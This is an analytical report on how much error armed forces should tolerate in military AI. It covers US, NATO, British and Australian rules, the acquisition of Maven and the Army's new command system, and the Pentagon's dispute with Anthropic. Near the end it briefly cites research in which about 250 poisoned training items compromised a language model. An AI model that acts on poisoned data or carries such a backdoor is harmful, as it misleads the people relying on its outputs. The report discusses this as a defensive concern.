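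The definition of "select" would be a good place to start updating the directive. Target selection currently means identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A specific group might be a particular formation of tanks, while "any tank of this model" is too general. Suppose software proposes 50 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes. The officer has formally selected each one, so every missile fired at them counts as semi-autonomous, even though the software did nearly all the identifying. An update could require the officer to have some evidence from outside the software before an approval counts as a selection.

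That change would address approvals that are only a formality, but it wouldn't get the software tested. The label "weapon" may matter less for testing than it seems. The safety standard already rates software by what it could cause and who could stop it, whatever its developers call it. The department could write a similar rule for any AI whose errors might lead to a strike, without changing the definition of a weapon.

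### The Senate's draft defence bill

Congress could settle some of these questions itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after the president signed NSPM-11. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The department could then no longer drop the review process by revising its own policy.

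The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in and end an attack. Systems would need fail-safes that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Another provision, which Senator Mark Kelly promoted, would ensure that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

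The draft is broader than the directive in one respect. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the armed forces to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would cover planning software that isn't a weapon. But it doesn't define appropriate judgment, so giving an officer a few seconds to reject a plan might be enough.

The draft would also set criteria for tests, requiring the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, and are robust enough to minimise failures. The wording is nearly the same as the directive's, and again includes no number. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, leaving few people to do the work.

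The most useful provision for setting an error limit is probably a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are far more common than fatal accidents. Reports that IFF kept failing in exercises, for example, might have led someone to fix it before 2003. To provide an error rate, the repository would also need to record how often units used each system, because ten reported misidentifications could come from 100 uses or 100,000.

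A separate proposal, described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would have a wider scope. It would let department staff and contractors report any AI system that causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse than before. It would cover the logistics tools for which the services have published no false-alarm or miss rates.

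The Senate draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, rather than allow it under stricter conditions. This in effect sets the tolerable error rate for that use at zero. No test could show that a model's error rate is zero, so only a ban can achieve it. The ban would not cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. It also seems that the ban would not stop a president from personally ordering a launch because an AI system had given a false warning of an attack.

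None of this was law by the autumn. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's text was still the committee version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging members to include robust safeguards in the final version. Congress does not appear to have enacted a final bill by early December.

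## What do NATO and allied rules require?

Britain grades its military AI projects by risk, whether or not they involve a weapon, and sends the riskiest to senior officials or ministers for approval. Australia asks for controls proportionate to the consequences but does not define risk grades. NATO relies on general principles. None of the three has published a maximum error rate.

### NATO's six principles

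NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to every kind of AI application, from parts forecasts to weapons.

The reliability principle requires each application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them throughout its life. An army that has tested a model on warships at sea must therefore test it separately on lorries in a town. It could set a stricter error limit for the second use, but the principle doesn't require one. The army could accept 10% wrong labels in both places and still comply, as long as it had defined and tested both uses.

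Governability requires that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that shows "unintended behaviour". That phrase fits a drone that flies off in the wrong direction better than an ordinary false positive. If tests show that a model mislabels 2% of objects, its users should expect some wrong labels every day. To apply the principle to such errors, somebody has to decide in advance what error rate would justify switching the model off, and then keep measuring the rate. Detecting a rise quickly takes a large sample. If staff check 100 labels a day and raise the alarm at five or more errors, they have only about a 56% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 5% on the first day.

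In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO reaffirmed the principles and said it wanted more standards, assessment templates and testing facilities to put them into practice. NATO also applies the principles to autonomous systems that use AI. Its plan for those systems refers to managing "different levels of autonomy" but sets no error limit for any level.

### What binds NATO's own bodies

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has one nominee from each member state, is supposed to put the principles into practice. NATO has told it to produce toolkits and a certification standard, which must not create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

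| | NATO's own commands and agencies | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Committed to them | Committed to them as a baseline, alongside national rules |
| Self-assessments | Project leaders complete them periodically | Not required |
| Toolkits | Written for their use | Voluntary |
| Certification standard | Must comply once NATO issues it | Voluntary |

NATO does not appear to have issued the certification standard by early December 2026. *Encoded Bias*, McDermid's article for the NATO Association of Canada, describes it as still in development. A 2026 paper from NATO's science organisation does propose a way to assess systems against the principles. In an answer on 20 October, a British minister said only that Britain was working with its allies to advance NATO's approach (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

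NATO's planned certificate may show little about a system's accuracy. It would be based on a process standard, so it would presumably certify that developers had taken certain steps, such as testing. Two target-recognition models could then both qualify even if one mislabelled 1% of objects and the other 20%.

### How Britain rates AI projects

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They cover, among much else, software that recognises objects, drafts courses of action or plans logistics. They do not cover public search engines, predictive text and office tools whose output carries little risk.

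Each use of AI needs an ethical risk rating. Staff combine the severity and likelihood of the possible harm into one of five ratings. "Ethical" is used broadly here and includes physical injury.

| Rating | Who approves | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases | Software that proposes strikes in a city |
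| Major | A body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee | Software that ranks casualties for evacuation |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency running the project, which may delegate the decision | A forecast of demand for pumps |

The examples are guesses, because the ministry has not published its framework for choosing a rating. The framework is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of cards on AI ethics.

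A logistics tool and a targeting tool would usually need approval from different people because of the harm each could do rather than its function. Software that counts destroyed lorries after a strike might get a lower risk rating than software that decides which wounded soldier a helicopter collects. A project with a high enough ethical risk can go to ministers even if its cost is below the usual financial thresholds.

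JSP 936 also gives special attention to AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force such as a missile strike, and to any use that is novel or contentious. Headquarters software that proposes targets might not count as a kinetic effect, just as it generally falls outside US Directive 3000.09. In Britain it would still need a risk rating, and it would go to a senior official if the rating were high.

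The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and working as intended. This gives project teams a reason to add safeguards, but an optimistic assumption can also let someone less senior approve the project. If a team assumes that reviewers will catch 95% of wrong targets but they catch only 20%, the real risk is far higher than the rating implies, and someone more senior should probably have made the decision. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 had several safeguards on paper, including two IFF modes, so a rating that assumed they all worked would have understated the risk.

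Teams have to reassess the risk throughout a system's life. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### How accurate a British system has to be

JSP 936 does not give a scale of dependability. Each project must set performance targets for its own operating conditions and demonstrate that it meets them with a degree of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". A targeting tool might therefore need 3,000 trials where a mapping tool needs 300. Under this rule, higher risk requires stronger evidence but not necessarily a lower error rate. A team could show with great confidence that its model is wrong no more than 20% of the time, and the approving official would then have to judge whether 20% is acceptable.

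Where AI replaces people or older software, JSP 936 offers a more practical test. The new system may qualify if it performs at least as well overall as what it replaces. For example, software that plans vehicle routes should carry no greater risk of failure than the people who used to plan them. The test sets a real limit only if someone has measured how often those people were wrong.

A limit based on human performance can be too loose if the people performed badly. In the US Air Force's third DASH trial, only 48% of the human plans were usable, so a tool that scored 50% would pass. JSP 936 partly guards against this by requiring teams to consider whether the old standard is still acceptable. It gives less guidance on the extra mistakes that result when software that is as accurate as people is used on many more objects.

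JSP 936 accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and warns that refusing to allow for this could waste much of the benefit of AI. It also says that teams must not use AI if the difficulty of checking it creates too much risk, and that an expert should check outputs that support important or risky decisions.

The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, says that AI can create safety risks that are hard to quantify. It still wants the aircraft's safety case to include these risks, along with the uncertainty about any estimate.

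### What is known of the British scheme in practice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each organisation must provide ethical assurance statements backed by evidence that auditors can check. The report says the work is at "a formative stage" and that the biggest problem is a shortage of qualified staff. JSP 936 had warned that its requirements were in many ways an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

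The report doesn't show how many projects received each rating or how many the approvers turned down. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether targeting tools face stricter limits than logistics tools in practice, or whether most projects of both kinds are rated "moderate".

Risk can also be hard to see when a tool is several steps away from a strike. Members of the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics panel warned in December 2025 that software used before the targeting stage can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later decisions (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). For example, a program that sorts intelligence reports might get a minor risk rating because it never proposes a target. Suppose one of those reports says that a barracks has become a school. If the program files it under the wrong town, the people who later choose the targets may never see it. The panel suggested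 tracking where AI had informed the many small steps before a decision, and how people had checked it.

That would be a big change for office software. The UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check AI output and does not centrally track AI use in policy documents, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which drew on a freedom of information request.

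### Australia's proportionate controls

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in March 2026, covers everything from maintenance software to weapons. It requires lawfulness, adherence to a set of principles, and "proportionate controls". These controls, such as testing, training and reviews after an incident, must match the likely and potential consequences, including unintended ones.

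An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must document and accept each system's risks and limitations. This officer also makes sure the system has a suitable form of human control, in which a person might approve each action or only supervise. When the system passes from the buyers to the unit that will use it, a new officer takes over and must receive this information.

The policy gives a commander little help in deciding how much checking is enough. It has no ratings like the British ones and no table of who approves what, so two officers could ask for very different amounts of testing on the same targeting tool and both call their choice proportionate. This flexibility has some value, since the same software may need very different controls in a desert and in a city.

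This is the main complaint in The Cove's article about the officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike. The article supports the policy but finds no published Australian standard for when the recommendation appears on the screen. Officials put more weight on accountability. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas summarises their view that AI aids human judgement while commanders remain accountable for outcomes. This makes the commander answerable for a mistaken strike but doesn't specify what the commander should have checked beforehand.

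To fill the gap, the article proposes a grid that combines five phases of targeting, from surveillance to assessing the damage, with three speeds of decision and three roles for AI, from supporting a decision to recommending and carrying out an attack. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure, which the article leaves the department to write. The proposed grid does not account for possible harm, so a planned strike on an empty airfield would share a cell with one on a block of flats. The department would have to add expected civilian harm, perhaps through the article's separate proposal for a second officer to approve the more dangerous strikes.

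### Human judgment and human control

The allies also describe the human role in different words.

| | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | All AI applications |
| United Kingdom | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | AI covered by JSP 936 |
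| Australia | "Human judgement and accountability" as central to responsible use | AI across the defence department and forces |
| 42 states, September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" | Lethal autonomous weapons |

The 42 states made their call in a joint statement at international talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Australia did not join them, according to The Cove's article.

Britain and the United States could approve the same drone, even though "control" sounds stricter than "judgment". A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley has exercised judgment, even if nobody can reach the drone afterwards, but it is less obvious that anyone controls it. One can argue, however, that limits on its flight time, area and permitted targets are a form of control, and JSP 936 lists such limits as ways to constrain a system.

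The Cove's article argues that the American, British and NATO wordings rest on the same law of war and differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. This seems right, and it means that the choice of wording does little to limit errors. How much control an officer has over software doesn't determine how often the software is wrong, so a program under an officer's complete control may still be wrong 40% of the time.

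The campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the British ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", Computer Weekly reports, while some officials find the policy too restrictive. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported in May 2026 that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that there must be a human in the loop but that forces must be able to remove the human when required. The ministry does not appear to have published a new policy since.

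### Acting on an ally's recommendation

In The Cove's scenario, an Australian officer receives a recommendation from an ally's model and has to ask the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The officer is bound by Australian law, but according to the article, Australian commanders working with allies in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

An error rate depends partly on whose rules define an error. Suppose an ally's model proposes 1,000 targets, and 20 of them are wrong by the ally's own rules. Another 50 are sites that the ally may attack but Australia may not, perhaps because Australia has stricter rules of engagement. The same list then has an error rate of 2% for the ally and 7% for Australia, even though the software works as its makers intended.

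The two armies may also want different degrees of certainty. If the ally shares every target that is at least 90% likely to be genuine, a receiving army that wants 99% before a strike near houses has to find more evidence. Checking with another sensor adds little if the ally's model has already used that sensor, and an officer who receives only a location and a score can't tell which sensors the model used.

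JSP 936 says that before Britain uses AI developed elsewhere, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. By contrast, officers only "should" check, as far as possible, how an ally will use British AI. JSP 936 notes that allies may share outputs as well as software, but its requirement for foreign systems refers to "AI and/or related data". It is therefore unclear whether a single target recommendation sent over a shared network would trigger the full check. Nobody could complete that check in ninety seconds anyway, so it has to be done before the operation.

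Such exchanges are likely to become more common. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, with a basic version promised for 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* recommends planning explicitly for links with allied systems and testing them at a realistic scale. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, note that Britain still relies on American technology and has a new AI partnership with the United States, announced in September. They call for safeguards such as mandatory testing. Britain has also gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its systems. This should make the systems more realistic, but they could end up better suited to Ukraine than to other places. NATO faces the same questions in its own headquarters because it has bought Maven.

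An ally may refuse to reveal how its model works or how it performed in tests. Rejecting all the model's recommendations could endanger the receiving army's troops, because some would concern real threats to them. A NATO certificate would help somewhat, but it would show that the ally had followed a process and wouldn't give the officer an error rate. The army could measure one itself, without seeing the code, by running the software on several hundred cases that its own analysts and lawyers had already judged by national rules and counting the disagreements. It would have to repeat the test after each significant update, so the ally would at least have to agree to announce those updates.

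## Who decides the acceptable error when armed forces buy AI?

An army that buys its own AI can ask for test results before it pays, but it usually can't get them from an ally. In the United States, deciding how much error is acceptable seems to fall mostly to the programme office, the team that manages a purchase. The Department of Defense has not published an error limit for either of the two large systems examined here, Maven and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control.

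### Where a limit could enter a purchase

Suppose an army wants software that labels vehicles in drone video, and the army will accept wrong labels on up to 2% of the vehicles. The army has five opportunities to enforce that limit.

| Stage | What the army could write down | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At most 2% wrong labels, in dust and rain as well as sunshine | The supplier concentrates on speed |
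| Test plan | The number of trials, the conditions, and who chooses the images | The supplier tests on its own favourite images |
| Contract | Payment only after a pass; access to logs; a right to retest | The army finds a fault but has to pay anyway |
| Acceptance | A named official who compares the results with the limit | Someone accepts the software because a unit is waiting for it |
| Updates | A new test for each version, and a way back to the old one | A better version for tanks turns out worse for lorries |

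The supplier will also care about the test plan, because a short test can fail a model that meets the requirement. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, testers need about 149 trials without a mistake. A model with a 1% error rate, half the army's limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time, and few suppliers would agree to let their payment depend on it. A test of 1,000 trials that allows up to 12 mistakes gives the army at least as much confidence, and the 1% model would pass it 79% of the time.

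Somebody then has to find and label 1,000 images that the developers have never seen, and do it again for the next version. So a dispute over the tolerable error rate can become one about who pays for the testing.

### What the Pentagon's software rules cover

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the department's rules cover how a programme office should handle these stages. They studied the department's preferred route for buying software, the software acquisition pathway, which has a planning phase and an execution phase.

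Lugo and Davis invented two programmes. One was an AI tool that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, often without a reliable connection to headquarters. The other was conventional software that works out fuel-efficient flight routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. For each, they looked up what some 20 policies and guides would require the office to write down or decide during the planning phase. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none. The flight planner served as a control, since guidance that was vague for both programmes would point to a general problem with the rules.

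| Concern | Rating for the targeting tool | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI guidance sits outside the core rules |
| Data | Partial | No minimum quality for the labels on training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Upkeep | Partial | No set point at which falling performance triggers retraining or a new approval |
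| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan for it, and no check before development |

For the flight planner, the rules were generally sufficient on all five.

Human oversight got a "partial" because the department has many principles calling for accountability, limits on use, and people who can intervene. But no planning document has to explain how an operator would supervise or override the targeting tool, and no review has to confirm that this is technically possible before development begins. An office could file every required document and still end up with a screen that shows one target and an "approve" button.

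Testing is labelled "explicit", but an office that overlooks the separate AI guidance may still test the tool like ordinary software, with one right answer for each input. The guidance helps an office define acceptable performance but does not prescribe a general error rate, so the programme team has to propose one. The official who approves the programme accepts whatever risk remains.

On updates, Lugo and Davis credit a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, which recommends test data that the government controls and supports standards that a new version must meet before use. But the memorandum exempts national security systems, so a real targeting programme might not have to follow it.

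One analyst, who has worked in defence purchasing, did all the ratings. The ratings describe written rules, so a competent office may do much better than the rules require. Lugo and Davis reply that the government must already know what to ask for, and that otherwise it will probably rely on the contractor's approach. They propose an AI branch of the pathway, whose planning documents would have to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version and a request for new approval. An office would then have to write down its limits, though it could still choose lax ones.

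### Maven's spread before its test standards

The department's May 2024 contract with Palantir for Maven was worth $480 million and initially covered five commands, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A year later the department raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior official's conference remarks reported in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

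On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. He wrote that this would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". US forces had already been using Maven against Iran for nine days. Feinberg also let the research and engineering office change the timetable for any task that would delay delivery to the troops, an exception that could presumably cover testing.

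The department does not appear to have published those standards, an accuracy requirement or an independent test result, or to have confirmed that it met the September deadline. When DefenseScoop asked about the transition, a spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security. Some secrecy is justified. If the software failed in dust storms, for example, an enemy who knew this could move launchers during them. But the department could reveal that a limit exists, and who tested Maven against it, without giving the number.

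The case for buying first and formalising later is that this approach worked for Maven. Emelia Probasco, co-author of the CSET study on AI in ammunition supply, told DefenseScoop in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and she doubts that it would have grown so fast as a program of record. She also said that Maven lacked formal training because it wasn't a program of record.

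A military buyer loses bargaining power as it comes to depend on a product. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main platform for command could tie the US Defense Department to Palantir for a decade. If an update caused more errors, 100,000 users would have to wait for a fix or work around the errors.

It is also unclear how much control the department has over updates. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the platform as government-owned, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Suppliers of such services normally install updates themselves unless the contract gives the customer a say.

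Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so a single error limit for the whole contract would make little sense. In October the Marine Corps extended access to Maven from selected units on a secret network to all its commands, on any applicable network. With so many users, someone may well use the software in a way that no tester considered.

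NATO bought its own version in 2025. It said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from setting out the requirement. It does not appear to have published an accuracy requirement either.

### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army began its new command system with prototypes. It gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to equip one division, according to its announcement, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. Defense Daily reported that a team led by Lockheed Martin got $26 million to build a rival version of the shared data layer for another division.

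Both deals were "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the main federal purchasing regulation. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army is keeping its requirements flexible and has revised the main requirements document twice since May 2024, partly in response to tests. This flexibility suits software whose best uses become clear only once soldiers try it, but it also lets a buyer relax an error limit after a disappointing test. GAO's examples of the requirements describe what the system should be able to do, such as monitor its own data services, and none sets a maximum share of wrong outputs.

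In September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, warned that the Anduril prototype should be treated as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system didn't log what they did. One outside company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. BNN Bloomberg published these details in a Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

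Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such flaws. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. An Army official told Axios in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use.

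These security faults would also undermine a limit on error. An intruder who can change data unnoticed could move a friendly unit on the map, and an accuracy test done beforehand would not reveal it. Without a log, investigators may not be able to tell which output an officer relied on. The memo mattered because Chiulli was the prototype's authorising official, whose job was to decide whether its security risk was acceptable. No one outside the programme seems to have a comparable say over how often its outputs may be wrong.

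The Army tested the system with about 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). They also reported dropped connections, applications that lacked some of the data they needed, and overheating equipment. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. On the day the exercise ended, the Army said it would start sending core parts of the system to more units.

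General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, promised to reject anything that did not perform as advertised. To keep that promise, the Army needs a definition of failure that includes wrong outputs, which soldiers are less likely to notice than an overheating computer. The Army had also made its biggest choice before the exercise. It picked Anduril in June to lead the common data layer, after earlier trials with both divisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In October it awarded the company a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand the system, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

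Congress can set a limit more crudely, by withholding funds. In December 2025 it was considering a bill that would hold back half of the programme's development money until lawmakers had enough proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). A programme office would find this hard to ignore, but lawmakers would still have to decide how many errors a working system can make.

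### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also try to set limits. Manson (2026) reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that US forces were widely using Maven, which had Anthropic's Claude built in, against Iran. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions on lawful use and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

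Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of error. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, although he accepted that such weapons might be necessary for national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because of civil liberties, so better accuracy would not have resolved that objection.

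The government holds that the law and the officials answerable for national defence should set the limits on military AI, and that a private company should not have a veto. It also argued that a supplier able to influence its model after delivery is itself a security risk. A commander who relies on a tool in battle has good reason to worry that its maker might object halfway through. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to insulate it from decisions by company chiefs. The military would still need enough skilled staff to test that software.

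One argument for Anthropic's position is that developers often know best where their models fail. A crane manufacturer likewise sets a maximum load without usurping the customer's authority, but it can show the tests behind its figure. Anthropic does not appear to have published an error rate for Claude in autonomous targeting, or the error rate at which it would drop its objection to that use. The government's standard of "lawful use" doesn't provide an acceptable error rate either, because the law of war sets no minimum percentage of certainty.

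Other companies accepted broader terms. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but announced its own limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI says the contract bars the department from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause may rule out very little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite the directive. Elon Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses, according to press reports at the time.

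The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument about the company's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and don't establish whether Claude is accurate enough for any particular weapon.

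A contract could assign each side the questions it is better placed to judge. The supplier would have to disclose how often its model fails and in what conditions. It could refuse a use before signing, but not during an operation. The government would choose the acceptable error rate and be accountable for it. This would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance, or satisfied a company that thought the government's chosen rate was too high.

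Replacing Claude inside Maven also has a cost, because the department would have to test the parts that relied on it again.

### Who can stop a system that fails its tests?

The department's main independent tester is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He argued that it duplicated other offices' work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The further cut proposed for 2027 would come as the Senate's draft bill gave the office new duties for AI.

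The services do run their own tests. The Army's test command wrote detailed reports on Next Generation Command and Control, and GAO drew on one of them. But those testers work for the service that wants the system. A smaller central office can check fewer programmes from outside, so the acceptable error depends more on people who have a schedule to meet.

Even an independent test achieves little if managers can disregard it. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic objects that programme managers can acknowledge a failure, call it an "acceptable risk" and field the system anyway. He wants red teams, testers who attack a system as an enemy would, to be able to stop it being fielded. He would also require targeting models to cope with allied and captured vehicles, jammed sensors and lost communications. Contracts would require records of the training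 data's origins, measurements of the model's performance under attack, and logs that nobody can alter. Commanders in the field would have clear authority to switch off a faulty model.

Ruzic anticipates the objection that all this is too slow, arguing that a few weeks of testing take less time than the months of disruption after an army kills its allies by mistake. That is plausible for targeting, but he gives no figures for how often managers waive failed tests or how many accidents a block would have prevented.

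A red team with the power to block a system also needs an agreed error limit. A determined team can nearly always find some input that fools a model, so without a limit it would end up deciding the acceptable error by itself. Blocking a system can also keep something worse in use. Suppose the limit is 2%, the new software is wrong 3% of the time, and the staff it would assist are wrong 6% of the time. Rejecting the software would then result in twice as many errors as accepting it, at least until the supplier improved it.

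A waiver should therefore remain possible, but the programme manager shouldn't grant it. An official outside the programme could sign it, record the measured error rate and the reason for going ahead, and let it lapse after six months unless someone renews it. The official should also ask what happens if a commander later has to switch the system off, because a headquarters that relies on Maven for targeting may no longer have enough people to do the work by hand.

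## Should limits be stricter for graver decisions?

An official who signs a waiver for a faulty model needs some idea of how strict the error limit should have been. Supporters of graded limits think it should tighten as the possible harm grows. This principle faces serious objections, and even people who accept it disagree about how to sort decisions into tiers.

### The case for grading

The best reason for setting stricter limits on graver decisions is that some errors can be undone and others can't. A brigade that orders the wrong pumps can usually send them back or borrow others, but nobody can take back a strike. Suppose two errors would each do 10 units of harm if left alone, and only the first can be undone. Staff notice it in time in 80% of cases, and undoing it then reduces the harm to 1 unit. Its expected harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units, so an army could tolerate it about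 three and a half times as often as the second.

Reviewers' time is also scarce. Suppose a headquarters has 100 hours of review time a day to check 950 parts forecasts and 50 proposed targets. If the staff divide the time equally, they have six minutes for each output. If they spend one minute on each forecast instead, they have 101 minutes for each target. The extra time helps only if they can use it to find new evidence, because an officer who spends 101 minutes on an out-of-date file may still miss a school.

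A single error limit would be wrong for most uses. A limit of 2% would rule out a parts model that is right 75% of the time, even though the Defense Logistics Agency is now right only about 60% of the time. Raising the limit to 25% would allow that model, but it would also allow a targeting model that mislabels one vehicle in four.

Other safety-critical fields already set stricter limits for graver failures. Under the usual guidance for airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, while one that adds significantly to the crew's workload may occur up to once in 100,000. Armed forces could also set a different number for each level of harm, but they would need to work out their own numbers, because airliners fly in familiar conditions and don't face an enemy trying to deceive the autopilot.

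*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes varying the level of human involvement in civilian AI. In one example, a researcher reviews the patients whom software has selected for a clinical trial. In another, software processes reports of minor side effects and refers only the cases it can't handle to a person.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, favour regulating autonomous weapons according to risk, which requires a shared way of assessing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard of human control for all such weapons. They think milder control might be enough for defences against incoming rockets and missiles, but not for a weapon that picks its own targets in a populated area. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that armed forces should keep their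 established risk thresholds for decision support systems as well as autonomous weapons. It regards the AI industry's capability tests and red-teaming as weak substitutes for testing whether a system is fit for its military purpose.

### Errors that travel between functions

A looser limit for logistics makes sense only if logistics errors don't spread to other functions, and shared software makes them more likely to spread. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a scheduling tool that has to send four long-range missiles against one target and finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two free pilots. Without the pilots' training records, the tool can't check whether they are qualified to use that missile. A clerical error in those records could therefore cause a strike to fail, even though most people would class such records as office paperwork.

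An enemy can also gain access through office software. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned training items compromised a language model, and they consider such models risky even for routine administration.

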